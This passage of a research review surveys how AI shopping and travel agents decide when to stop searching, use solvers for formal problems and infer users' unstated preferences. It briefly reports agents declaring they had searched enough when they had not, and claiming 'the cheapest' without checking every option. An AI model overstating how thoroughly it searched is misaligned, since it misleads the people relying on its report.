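A similar pattern appears outside optimisation. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) examines scientific questions that require several linked facts. In 87.3% of the wrong answers, on average, the model had retrieved the correct evidence but failed to use it properly. The share falls to 58.6% if we count only cases in which the model had retrieved every linked fact.

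Together, these studies suggest that searching matters most when options are scattered and easy to compare, while reasoning matters most when choices affect one another. The model matters too, because a weak one may never collect enough information for its reasoning to be tested.

### When is it sensible to stop searching?

An agent that stops searching early may not be making a mistake. Searching takes time and money, as Simon pointed out, so the best policy may be to accept a good option rather than keep looking for a slightly better one.

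Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out when to stop in a simple version of this problem. In his model, Pandora has several closed boxes with unknown rewards and pays a fee to open each one. She can stop at any time and keep the best reward she has found. A box's reservation price is the reward she would need to have already found for the expected gain from opening that box to equal its fee. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

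Looking for the lowest price in several shops is one of Weitzman's own examples. Suppose hotel prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between $1,000 and $1,400, each search reveals one new price, and the best so far is $1,100. The next price has a one-in-four chance of being lower, and if it is, it will save $50 on average. One more search therefore saves an average of $12.50. For any best price *b* in that range, the calculation is:

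expected saving = (*b* − 1,000) ÷ 400 × (*b* − 1,000) ÷ 2 = (*b* − 1,000)² ÷ 800

The agent should continue while this saving is greater than the cost of a search. The table shows the resulting policy if there are always more prices to look at:

| Cost of one search | Stop once the price is below | Average number of searches | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1,009 | 45 | $1,004 |
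| $1 | $1,028 | 14 | $1,014 |
| $12.50 | $1,100 | 4 | $1,050 |
| $50 | $1,200 | 2 | $1,100 |

Stopping at $1,100 makes sense if each search costs $12.50 or more, but taking the first price within a $1,400 budget makes sense only if each search costs at least $200.

One hotel search usually returns several offers, so it can be worth much more than seeing a single price. If the best offer so far is $1,100, a search that returned ten unrelated prices would save about $65 on average. Prices for the same dates tend to rise and fall together, so the real saving would probably be lower.

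In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list delay, fees, a more crowded context for the model, and greater exposure of private data as drawbacks of searching. They trained a small program to choose how many tools to give an agent by weighing the value of more tools against their drawbacks. On a set of customer-service tasks, it cut the average number of information tools from 7 to 4.4, and the agent succeeded about as often.

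An agent therefore has good reason to stop early if the traveller needs an answer immediately, if the last room may sell while it keeps looking, or if the price is already so low that another search would probably cost more than it saved. Someone who asks for the cheapest room presumably doesn't want to spend $5 looking for a saving of $1. Even an ideal agent would sometimes miss the best option under these conditions, so a test that counted every miss as a failure would be too harsh.

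This excuse is much weaker for the agents in *COMPASS*, where searches cost the traveller nothing, the rooms can't sell out, and the traveller has explicitly asked for the best option. If a search costs ten cents, an agent that stops at $1,100 saves ten cents but gives up an expected $12.50. In a commercial service, the company might pay for the searches while the traveller pays for the hotel, so the company could save money by having the agent stop too soon.

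An agent that stops early can at least say how much it checked. If it says "This is the cheapest of the six weeks I checked", the hiker can decide whether to continue the search. "This is the cheapest" may be false if the agent has not checked the rest of August.

The calculation also requires the range of prices before the search starts, which the agent usually doesn't have. After finding prices of $1,250, $1,300 and $1,350, it may have no evidence that a room for $1,062.60 exists. Weitzman notes that the model leaves out learning about one price from another. For example, an unexpectedly cheap room in late August could make the neighbouring dates worth checking.

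The first few results can help an agent estimate that range, but only if they are a fair sample. Li and colleagues point out that stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable when the order is unbiased but risky when a shop controls it. A shop that puts expensive products first will make further searching look less worthwhile than it is.

The need to limit searching also doesn't excuse an agent that already has all the information it needs. In most of GPT-5.6 Sol's misses in *AlgoWorlds*, the model had already obtained a complete set of facts. More reasoning would have required more computation, but the model was running at its maximum setting and had no instruction to save effort.

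*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) tested whether language models weigh the benefits of searching further against the drawbacks when they decide whether to stop. In one task, a version of Pandora's problem, one of several boxes contains a prize. If each check reduces the prize by 10%, the agent should guess once it is more than 90% sure of a box, and otherwise check the most likely one. Even small models could reason about this trade-off, but models struggled to do so in two more realistic tasks without extra help.

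*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that kept searching a failing source after judging its results useless. Agents told that they could answer without evidence stopped indiscriminately, while those given a fixed budget of steps tended to stop at the limit. Even an explicit rule for when to stop only partly worked. The tests included models as small as Qwen3-8B, and stronger agents may do better. But Li and colleagues reviewed 200 shopping runs by a range of models, including recent ones, and found that agents often declared they had searched enough whether or not they had found the best product.

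## Do code, solvers or training close the gap?

An agent can have every price it needs and still recommend a poor combination. One remedy is for the language model to turn the request into a formal problem and for a solver, which is an ordinary program, to compare the options and find the optimum.

Ju, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *To the Globe (TTG)*, trained a model to translate travel requests into a symbolic form, which a solver then used to work out the itinerary. The translations were exactly right about 91% of the time, and the itineraries scored 0.979 against the optimal cost, where 1 is a perfect match.

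Writing code helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 plan national-park trips, but those programs mainly searched and sorted. A solver can also prove that no better combination exists, as long as the model has described the problem correctly.

### Three laptops as a set of clauses

A request can be described to a solver as a maximum-satisfiability (MaxSAT) problem, which consists of yes-or-no variables and clauses. Each clause requires at least one of several statements to be true. Clauses are either hard or soft, and each soft clause has a weight. The solver searches for an answer that satisfies every hard clause and minimises the total weight of the unsatisfied soft clauses.

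Suppose a user has $1,000 for a laptop and would like a light one with long battery life. Battery life matters more to the user, so it gets a weight of 3 and lightness gets a weight of 2.

| Laptop | Price | Light | Long battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | Yes | No |
| B | $800 | No | Yes |
| C | $1,100 | Yes | Yes |

If the variable A means "the agent buys laptop A", and likewise for B and C, the request becomes seven clauses:

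| Clause | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A or B or C | Hard | Buy at least one laptop |
| not A or not B | Hard | Don't buy both A and B |
| not A or not C | Hard | Don't buy both A and C |
| not B or not C | Hard | Don't buy both B and C |
| not C | Hard | C costs more than $1,000 |
| A or C | Soft, weight 2 | Buy a light laptop |
| B or C | Soft, weight 3 | Buy one with a long battery life |

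Laptop C would satisfy both wishes, but the budget clause rules it out. The agent must buy exactly one laptop, so it has to choose between A and B. Buying A leaves the battery wish unsatisfied, at a penalty of 3, while buying B leaves only the lightness wish unsatisfied, at a penalty of 2, so B is optimal.

Hard clauses enforce a budget for several products by forbidding combinations that exceed it. If the budget is $1,000, a desk costs $600 and a chair costs $500, the clause "not desk or not chair" rules out buying both.

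The penalties do not depend on which wish comes first, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol's laptop choices in *CAVEAT*. An agent can compare three laptops without a solver, but deciding whether to buy each of 50 products involves more than a quadrillion possible combinations.

### How well do models write the clauses?

*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 300 problems of three kinds. Scheduling problems involve deciding when to start each job. Set-cover problems involve choosing collections that together include every required item. Independent-set problems involve finding the largest group in which no two members conflict. Each problem comes in four versions, one without user preferences and three with different preferences.

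The models wrote Python programs that built the clauses and called an exact solver. In one variant they first wrote a plan listing the variables, constraints and preferences. For comparison, the same models also answered directly, reasoned step by step, or wrote Python without a solver. An answer counted only if it was feasible and as good as the known optimum:

| Model and problem | Direct answer | Step by step | Code, no solver | Solver | Solver after a plan |
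|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, independent set | 0% | 2% | 13% | 32% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5, scheduling | 0% | 0% | 9% | 41% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5, set cover | 29% | 33% | 45% | 76% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder, independent set | 0% | 0% | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder, scheduling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Coder, set cover | 17% | 27% | 25% | 49% | 29% |

Ordinary code helped GPT-5.5 much less than a solver did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best results, with 56%, 59% and 87% when it planned first. Planning helped both models but often hurt the weaker ones, perhaps because they copied mistakes from the plan into the program or could not turn a good plan into working code.

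The solver's advantage over newer models may be smaller on easier kinds of problem. GPT-5.6 Sol needed no code for the basket-assembly problems in *AlgoWorlds*, which closely resemble set cover.

Preferences caused most of the remaining failures. With a plan and a solver, GPT-5.5 found the optimum for 92% of the scheduling problems without preferences, but for only 20% under two of the three sets of preferences. On independent-set problems, its rate fell from 96% to 8% under the hardest set of preferences. The solver was the same throughout, so the models probably often wrote clauses that did not match the request, though some programs may have crashed or run out of time.

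In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants to fit six jobs into eight time slots. Some jobs must come before others, and each job has a preferred deadline. Reasoning step by step, GPT-5.5 put two jobs in the wrong order. With a solver, it produced a schedule that met every requirement and missed only one deadline, which no schedule could have met.

The user had also asked for the earliest schedule if several were equally good. The solver's schedule leaves the first slot empty, although every job could run one slot earlier without missing any more deadlines. GPT-5.5 seems to have left this tie-break out of the clauses or written it wrongly.

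### An exact answer to the wrong question

A solver finds the optimum of the problem it receives, which may not be the user's problem. If the model swaps the two weights in the laptop example, the solver will return A. If the agent's search missed a fourth laptop that costs $950 and has both features, the solver will still return B, because B is the best of the three in its input. The user would probably notice if the model left out the budget and bought C for $1,100. But A and B are both reasonable laptops, so the other two mistakes are much harder to spot.

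*SemOPT* (2026) separates these semantic errors, in which the program runs but misrepresents the request, from syntactic errors, in which the program fails or the solver finds the problem infeasible. In the *NLData2Opt* test (October 2026), programs consistently ran more often than they reached the correct objective value. Orvalho and colleagues let models retry up to five times after an error message, but a program with the wrong weights doesn't produce one.

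The same strengths and weaknesses appear in shopping. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that websites should offer agents typed actions, functions such as "search for a product" that return prices and ratings in a fixed format. An agent can then write a short program that calls these functions instead of clicking through pages.

In one case study, a user needs a bed frame, mattress, desk, chair, floor lamp, air purifier and carpet. The user wants three candidates for each, then the combination with the highest overall rating that costs at most $1,000. An agent that clicked through the pages chose items one by one until it exceeded the budget, then stopped. It left some categories unfilled and passed over cheaper products that would have kept the total within budget. With typed actions, the agent wrote a program that checked the 2,187 (3⁷) combinations and kept the highest-rated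 one within the budget.

That set is the best of 2,187 combinations, but those combinations included only three desks, and the shop sells far more. The program also added up the star ratings, so half a star on the lamp counted as much as half a star on the mattress. A user who sleeps badly might care more about the mattress and prefer a different set.

In the companion example, a traveller asked for hotels in Anchorage ranked by their total distance to several museums. The clicking agent measured one long route through all the museums, while the program correctly added up the distance from the hotel to each one. Jiang and colleagues chose these two examples from more than 100 tasks, all of which the typed actions completed, so the examples don't show how often clicking goes wrong.

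Shao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Travel Solver*, add preferences that the traveller has not stated. A language model reads up to 25 of a person's Google reviews and lists the five things the person most often likes and the five most often dislikes. Another program narrows the possible places down to 50, and a solver plans the trip. An attraction earns 10 points for each liked feature it has and 20 for each disliked feature it lacks. The solver then minimises:

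(total cost − budget) − (sum of the attractions' points)

With GPT-4o as the language model, this system met every requirement in 96.6% of 1,000 test requests, compared with 0.4% when GPT-4o planned the trips directly. A language-model judge also rated the plans as more personal when the system included the steps for inferring preferences.

Shao and colleagues describe the first part of the formula as minimising the deviation from the budget. But the plan may not exceed the budget, so the formula favours spending as little as possible. The total cost covers flights, hotels and meals, while only attractions earn points. The solver therefore picks the cheapest suitable flights, hotel and restaurants among the candidates, even for a traveller with a large budget whose reviews often praise good food.

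The formula gives attractions no cost and no negative points, so a full day always scores at least as well as a quiet one. The limits allow two or three attractions a day, and nothing in the formula favours two over three. An attraction with none of the traveller's likes or dislikes scores 100, while one with all five likes and three of the dislikes scores 90. Shao and colleagues add 10 points for each like and subtract 20 for each dislike because they believe that avoiding bad experiences often matters more than including good ones, which may be true of most travellers but not of everyone.

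### How agents and experts handle a client's objective

Professional projects are a harder test, because the client's documents don't set out a neat problem. In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned paid consulting projects worth $3.68 million into 31 tasks from ten industries, published in October. Agents receive the client's files, can question a simulated client, and write and run their own programs. Wang and colleagues compare each result with the expert solution that the client accepted.

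The usual gap almost disappears when the agents' solutions are feasible. Across 11 models, feasible solutions averaged 97% to 101% of the expert's quality. The share of solutions that were feasible varied much more, from 45% for Hy3 to 88% for Grok 4.6. When infeasible solutions counted as zero, Grok 4.6 averaged 87% of the expert's quality, and infeasible solutions accounted for 11.6 of the 13.5 points it lost. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% in the same setup and 94% when it ran in Codex, a different coding tool.

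GPT-5.6 Sol usually missed the optimum in *AlgoWorlds*, where it could not write code. The problems in the two tests differ, but code and solvers probably remove much of the difficulty of calculating. Matching an expert is easier than finding the optimum, because the expert's solution only had to satisfy the client. Each model's average quality also excludes its infeasible solutions.

The expert solutions and the agents' programs also treated objectives differently:

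| Method | Agents | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised the client's objective directly | 73.6% | 61.3% |
| Used a substitute objective as a guide | 26.4% | 38.7% |
| Called a general-purpose solver | 78.0% | 93.5% |
| Split the problem into parts | 23.2% | 41.9% |

Using a substitute for the client's objective can be reasonable when a problem is too large to solve in one piece. For example, an expert might schedule a month one week at a time and score each week with a simpler formula that also leaves room for later jobs. The expert used a solver in most of these cases too. Agents kept to the client's objective more often than the expert did, but they were also more likely to list every candidate or follow a simple rule, such as always taking the cheapest next job. Listing every candidate may work for the current data but become far too slow as the client's business grows.

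Mistakes in formulating objectives and in handling uncertain information together made up 69% of Grok 4.6's recorded errors. Wang and colleagues' grading instructions give an example of how small such a mistake can be. An agent has to decide how many hire bikes to move between stations, using four possible patterns of demand. It should minimise the cost of moving bikes plus the average loss across the four patterns:

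correct: moving cost + (sum of the four losses ÷ 4)

wrong: (moving cost + sum of the four losses) ÷ 4

Suppose a move costs $40 and reduces the average loss by $25, so it isn't worth making. The wrong formula counts its cost as only $10, which makes it look worthwhile. The resulting plan can still satisfy every rule about bikes and stations, so for tasks like this one, Wang and colleagues have a language model read the agent's program as well as checking its output.

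### Training models to choose better

A solver may be too slow or unavailable where the agent works, so some researchers try to improve the model's own choices. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, June 2026) describes a way to use a solver as a teacher. The model builds its answer one step at a time, and after each step the solver calculates the best final result still possible.

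Suppose a bag holds 10 kg. One item weighs 6 kg and is worth $90, and two others each weigh 5 kg and are worth $70. Taking the $90 item first looks best but leaves no room for anything else. Taking a $70 item first leaves room for the other, for a total of $140. The solver therefore assigns $90 to the first opening move and $140 to the second.

During training the model proposes eight steps, and a program compares every pair. A valid step beats an invalid one, and a step with a higher value beats one with a lower value. Each step's score is:

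(wins − losses) ÷ 7

If five proposals are for a $70 item, two are for a $90 item and one is invalid, each $70 proposal scores 3/7, each $90 proposal scores −4/7 and the invalid one scores −1. Training then makes the higher-scoring steps more likely.

Astorga and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the finished answer. They used Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, and tested it without a solver on new problems that took four steps:

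| Task | Training | Feasible | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | None | 12.2% | 0.8% |
| Packing a bag | Reward for the final answer | 24.3% | 2.0% |
| Packing a bag | Solver's ranking of each step | 23.1% | 10.5% |
| Assigning people to roles | None | 10.9% | 1.2% |
| Assigning people to roles | Reward for the final answer | 75.6% | 9.0% |
| Assigning people to roles | Solver's ranking of each step | 81.4% | 9.3% |

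On the packing task, both methods produced about the same share of feasible answers, but the solver's ranking taught the model to choose better among them, making it five times as likely to find the best one. On role assignment, both methods mainly taught the model to follow the rules. Feasible answers became common much faster than optimal ones, so the gap between their shares grew from about 10 percentage points to 72.

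In a related experiment, training a model on role assignment improved its optimisation scores on that task and on two other kinds of problem. Training on mathematics or programming barely changed the scores. All of these models are much smaller than the ones people use as agents, so the gains may not carry over.

Cheng, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior2Trip*, applied reinforcement learning to whole trips in August 2026. Their agent infers preferences from an average of about 40 clicks, saved places and bookings. The places are real listings from a Chinese travel platform, but a language model generated the histories by playing travellers with known tastes. The agent searches with tools, keeps notes and writes a plan. Its reward is:

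format × (common-sense score + preference score) − penalty

The format score is 1 for a properly structured plan and 0 otherwise, and the penalty is 1 if any tool or memory call fails. The model writes several plans for each request, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards.

On the hardest tasks, this training raised the share of Qwen3-8B's plans that met every requirement from zero to 4.3%. The larger Qwen3-14B reached 5.0%. Training it to imitate worked examples instead gave 0.3%, and GPT-4.1, a much older model than today's best, reached 0.5%. The trained Qwen3-8B also passed 9.0% of requests in *TravelPlanner*, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4.1.

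These are large relative gains, but 19 out of 20 plans still failed on the hardest tasks. A language-model judge was far more lenient and passed 74.3% of Qwen3-14B's plans. The travel history saved the user some effort, since without it the trained Qwen3-8B needed about five rounds of feedback from a simulated user to do as well on the hardest tasks.

Cheng and colleagues treat each preference as a requirement that a plan either meets or breaks. Two plans that meet every requirement earn the same reward, even if the traveller would much prefer one of them, so this training cannot teach the agent to pick the better plan. To teach that, the reward would need to reflect how much each preference matters to that traveller. The simulated parents and principals in Drossman and colleagues' school-schedule test had such weights, but a real user's clicks and bookings don't include them.

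## How can an agent learn preferences the user has not spelled out?

Each click or booking is evidence of how much weight the user gives to each feature of an option. Someone who picks a cheap, basic hotel over a comfortable, expensive one probably cares more about price than comfort. An agent can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much more confident it should become in that conclusion.

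### What one choice reveals

Suppose the user cares only about price and comfort, with weights that add up to 1. The agent considers two possible weights on price, 0.8 and 0.3, and assigns a 50% probability to each. It offers two hotels, each scored from 0 to 1 on price and comfort, where a higher price score means a cheaper hotel. Hotel A scores 0.9 on price and 0.3 on comfort, while Hotel B scores 0.4 on price and 0.9 on comfort.

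People sometimes pick the option they like less, because they are in a hurry or misread something. A logistic choice rule allows for this:

chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (utility of A − utility of B)))

The sensitivity *s* says how reliably the user picks the better option. At zero every choice is a coin flip, and at very high values the user never makes a mistake. With a sensitivity of 5, the two possible users behave like this:

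| Weight on price | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.802 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.206 |

The user chooses A, so the agent applies Bayes' rule:

probability that the weight is 0.8 = (0.5 × 0.802) ÷ (0.5 × 0.802 + 0.5 × 0.206) ≈ 0.80

If the user had chosen B, the probability would have fallen to about 0.20.

The average weight on price has now risen from 0.55 to 0.70, which can change what the agent recommends next. For example, suppose there are two new hotels, C, which scores 0.8 on price and 0.4 on comfort, and D, which scores 0.5 and 0.9. Before the choice, C had an expected utility of 0.62 and D had 0.68, so the agent would have recommended D. Now C has 0.68 and D has 0.62, so it recommends C. This could still be a mistake, because there is a one-in-five chance that the weight is really 0.3, in which case recommending C has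 a regret of 0.26.

The answer also depends on how reliable the agent thinks the user is. With a sensitivity of 1, the same choice raises the probability only to 0.57, and the agent still recommends D.

A worse problem is that the user may have chosen A for a reason the agent never considered, such as a nearby station. The agent would then become more confident about how much the user cares about price, without good reason. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a way to catch such mistakes. After each choice, people see in plain language what the model would infer from it, and can confirm or edit the inference. An agent can also learn directly from what users say. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) used Bayesian updates to infer a user's flight preferences from how the user asked for each flight.

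Small language models don't seem to make these updates reliably without special training. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, used a five-round game. In each round the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which the user prefers. The user has four weights, one each for departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each weight takes one of five values, so there are at most 625 combinations.

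The researchers compared Gemma-2 9B's recommendations with those of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. Before further training, the model matched the program about as often as random guessing would. It matched 69% of the time after training on the flights the user really preferred, and 84% after training on the program's recommendations. Training on the program's recommendations worked better even though they are sometimes wrong, especially in early rounds. A likely reason is that the correct answer in an early round depends on preference weights nobody could know yet, whereas the program's answer depends only on the evidence so far.

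### From two possible weights to 200

Real preferences involve more than two possible weights. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that keeps 200 guesses at the user's weights, each with its own probability. After every answer, the system raises the probability of the guesses that made this answer likely and lowers that of the others. When a few guesses hold most of the probability, it copies the most probable ones with small random changes, so that it doesn't settle on a handful too early. It recommends the option with the highest expected utility across all 200 guesses.

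The weights apply to broad dimensions, which GUIDE calculates from measured features. In the investment version, for example, a portfolio scores lower on one dimension if it has high risk and volatility, and higher if it holds bonds. GUIDE can add dimensions during the conversation if the user mentions something new.

GUIDE updates the same 200 guesses from several kinds of answer. The user can choose between two portfolios, as in the hotel example, or say which of two dimensions matters more. If the user writes "I love volatility", a language model converts the sentence into a score for each dimension. Some statements, such as "nothing above 40% risk", can't be expressed as weights. GUIDE stores these as rules that either exclude portfolios or count against guesses that conflict with them.

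Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on five simulated investors, played by Claude Sonnet 5, who had to choose from 75 portfolios. Each investor had a hidden utility function. The table gives the average regret over 50 simulations, for GUIDE, for two simpler versions, and for two systems from 2024 called OPEN and PEBOL:

| Turn | GUIDE | Comparisons only | Comparisons only, no new dimensions | OPEN | PEBOL |
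|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.279 | 0.444 | 0.678 | 0.651 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.281 | 0.541 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.237 | 0.560 | 0.461 |
| 8 | 0.056 | 0.025 | 0.126 | 0.519 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.085 | 0.457 | 0.392 |
| 15 | 0.081 | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.455 | 0.348 |

GUIDE learned quickly, but its regret more than doubled between turns 5 and 15. The version that asked only for comparisons between portfolios kept its gains. Tiwari and colleagues think that a late question of a different type can disturb guesses that already fit well. In normal use GUIDE would stop once its ranking of the portfolios settled, which should avoid some of this increase.

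They credit GUIDE's good start partly to a national survey of investors, which supplies its initial assumptions about what people similar to the user tend to want. Their results don't show much benefit from the survey alone. Adding it to the simplest version changed the regret at turn 1 from 0.442 to 0.444 and didn't lower it at any later turn in the table. The large improvement came when GUIDE could also look for new dimensions, although the survey may help when combined with that search.

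Ordinary language models came closer to matching GUIDE than the older systems did. Compared with GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 interviewing the investors, GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors and was roughly level for the rest. The test suited GUIDE because the investors' hidden utilities were weighted sums, the same form that GUIDE assumes. A real investor might care about fees only above some level, or not know the answer to a question about volatility.

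### Which wish matters least?

When no option meets every requirement, the agent only needs to know which requirement the user would give up first, not how much each one matters. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tested this with 122 requests for cars. In each request, a simulated buyer has two or four requirements that no car in the catalogue satisfies together. The buyer's hidden weights on those requirements determine which one the agent should relax.

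One buyer wants a Chevrolet pickup. A price of at most $24,515 is a "must-have", and the buyer would "strongly prefer" a large truck. Flex-fuel is "a nice-to-have", and 20 miles per gallon on the highway is "more of a 'nice floor' than a hard line".

Kurmaz compared three ways for a language model to turn such remarks into priorities. In local weighting, the model scores each wish using only the buyer's answer about that wish. In global weighting, it divides a total weight of 1 among the wishes at the end, based on the whole conversation. In pairwise ranking, it compares every pair of wishes in both orders, and the wishes are ranked by how often they are judged more important. Any of these methods should give the pickup buyer's price limit high priority. Choosing between the fuel and the mileage is much harder, and a model that scores the two answers separately could easily give them the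 same weight.

Training improved the local and global methods on a small model, Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Relaxed the right wish | Also recommended the right car |
|---|---|---|
| Local, before training | 44% | 36% |
| Local, after training | 52% | 48% |
| Global, before training | 40% | 28% |
| Global, after training | 56% | 36% |

These percentages come from only 25 test requests, so global weighting leads by one request in the first column and local weighting leads by three in the second.

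After training, the agent with global weighting found a matching car in 24% of the conversations without relaxing any of the user's wishes. Kurmaz had made sure that no car satisfied all the wishes, so these errors must have come from missing a wish or recording one wrongly, rather than from misjudging which wishes mattered most.

Kurmaz used the pairwise method without training it, and it did poorly. On requests with two wishes, where guessing would be right half the time, Qwen3-8B relaxed the right wish in 49% of cases with pairwise ranking, 63% with local weighting and 66% with global weighting. A simple rule that ignores the buyer's priorities and keeps the fewest matching cars also scored 49%. Kurmaz didn't test larger models, which would probably interpret the buyers' remarks better.

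### Do agents get to know a returning customer?

Preferences often carry over from one purchase to another. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) gives the example of a user who picks cheap restaurants and economy flights without ever saying they prefer low prices. An agent that noticed the pattern could apply it to hotels and ask fewer questions.

*Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (Yang, Yen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can learn preferences the user has not spelled out. A simulated customer shops for ten kinds of product in a row, such as hair gel, packaged rice and almonds. The agent can ask questions before each recommendation, gets the customer's reaction afterwards, and keeps the full record of earlier conversations. GPT-4o plays the customer from a written profile. Beforehand,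 GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated every product for that customer from 0 to 100, and these ratings serve as the customer's utilities.

The study first appeared in November 2025, and a later version added GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Models generally made better recommendations as a conversation went on, but none did better with the tenth product than with the first. They also didn't compensate by asking more questions.

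One possible explanation is that knowing a customer's preferences for one product, such as hair gel, doesn't help with an unrelated one, such as almonds. To check this, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 attempt each conversation five times, picked one in which it asked about something meaningful, and used that conversation as the history for the next product. Over ten products, regret fell and the agent needed fewer questions. In one series, it began with narrow questions, such as whether the customer wanted solar-powered or low-voltage lights. By the sixth product it asked how the customer weighed sustainability against price, and by the tenth it only had to confirm that the customer liked natural materials.

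These series show that earlier conversations contained useful information, but not how much a typical agent could gain, because choosing the conversations by hand may have favoured lucky ones. In a separate trial, a person asked six questions about how a customer kept a desk, and the agent then found the best of 26 organisers. On its own, the agent had repeatedly chosen one rated 37.5 points lower.

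GPT-4o did no better when it wrote a summary after each conversation to use in the next, or when it received the exact regret instead of a comment from the customer. This may be partly because the instructions told agents to ask as few questions as possible. A question about the customer's general values is most useful for later purchases, so an agent trying to finish the current one quickly has little reason to ask it.

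### Finding a school timetable through conversation

Agents learned users' preferences within a single conversation, and the school-timetable study by Drossman and colleagues (April 2026) describes how in the most detail. Boston had earlier tried to redesign school hours with optimisation software, but the attempt failed because the people affected felt excluded. San Francisco let parents, principals and officials explore the options themselves, and Drossman and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could guide them.

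Ten schools with three possible start times allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, timetables. The researchers created 109 hidden utility functions of the kind described earlier, which combine one school's start time, the largest number of schools' students starting together and the average change from current times. GPT-4.1 played four simulated people for each function, 436 in all. Two of the four speak vaguely and two precisely, and one of each pair gets more detailed feedback on the timetables.

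One of them is a parent at Ortega, a pre-kindergarten, who speaks vaguely and asks for an earlier start. The parent's hidden utility is 0.252 for a 7:50 start at Ortega or 0.126 for 8:40, plus 0.416 if the average change is at most 11.5 minutes, plus 0.332 if fewer than 2,500 students start together. The main timetables the agent showed were worth the following:

| Ortega's start | Average change | Most students at once | Parent's utility |
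|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 (original proposal) | 8.5 minutes | 2,565 | 0.416 |
| 7:50 | 19.5 minutes | 2,453 | 0.584 |
| 8:40 | 11.5 minutes | 2,565 | 0.542 |
| 8:40, more change allowed | 14.5 minutes | 2,560 | 0.126 |
| 9:30 (final choice) | 11.5 minutes | 2,453 | 0.748 |

The best timetable gives Ortega the start time that the parent likes least. An agent that did exactly what the parent first asked would have stopped at 0.584. The parent noticed the effect on other schools only after seeing the 7:50 timetable, and then had to find out which combinations were possible.

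Across all 436 people, the agent found an optimum in 65.1% of full conversations, compared with 16.7% when it had only one message. People who know they will get a single reply might say more, so the researchers told them to put everything into that message, which raised the rate to only 26.3%. In full conversations, the agent found an optimum for precise speakers 73.4% of the time and for vague ones 56.9% of the time. When precise speakers tried to say everything in one message, the rate was only 33.5%.

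### What the agent needs besides conversation

The 65.1% belongs to the most carefully designed of four agents, all using GPT-4.1:

| Design | Found an optimum | Average share of best utility | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its own programs, with no briefing | 31.4% | 0.81 | 8.8 |
| Gets a briefing and a starting model, and writes changes in code | 50.2% | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| Same, but gets the solver's results as a readable timetable | 54.8% | 0.88 | 6.1 |
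| Same briefing and timetable, but uses four fixed tools instead of code | 65.1% | 0.93 | 6.5 |

The briefing made the largest difference, a 19-point rise, but this doesn't measure the effect of better instructions alone. Without the briefing, the agent had to learn about the schools from the user, and it often tried timetables one by one instead of using a solver. Part of the gain came from avoiding this work, and the briefed agent also had a ready-made program to run the solver.

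The readable timetable kept the agent from misreading the solver's output. Without it, the agent sometimes described a timetable that the solver had never produced, so the user reacted to the wrong one.

The fixed tools let the agent set or forbid a school's start time, change the balance between the two district-wide goals, cap either goal, or remove a restriction. They don't cover every request, but they can't break the model. An agent that wrote code once offered to let a principal leave some schools without a start time. The principal agreed, and the agent rewrote the rules so that one pre-kindergarten no longer needed a start time. A principal who can't read the code can't spot such an error.

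The fixed tools gave GPT-4.1 a larger advantage than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-5 a smaller one than either:

| Model | Fixed tools | No briefing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.4% | 11.0% | 23.4 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.1% | 31.4% | 33.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 63.3% | 44.7% | 18.6 points |

With the fixed tools, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1, although it called the solver about twice as often. Drossman and colleagues designed the tools and instructions for GPT-4.1 and suggest that adjusting them for GPT-5 would help. Much stronger models are now available, so the gap may have narrowed further. However, ten schools are few enough for an agent to manage by trial and error. A district with hundreds of schools would be a harder test for an agent without a solver.

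### How much does the feedback tool help?

Whenever the agent proposed a timetable, the simulated people checked it against their hidden utility function with a tool that no real parent has. One version of the tool shows only whether the timetable is the best possible. The other shows the timetable's utility, the maximum utility and which goals the timetable meets. It can also suggest a target, such as fewer than 1,950 students at once.

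The more detailed version clearly raised the results of the agent with fixed tools, especially for vague speakers:

| Speaker | One exchange | Conversation, yes-or-no feedback | Conversation, detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 15.6% | 44.0% | 69.7% |
| Precise | 17.9% | 70.6% | 76.1% |

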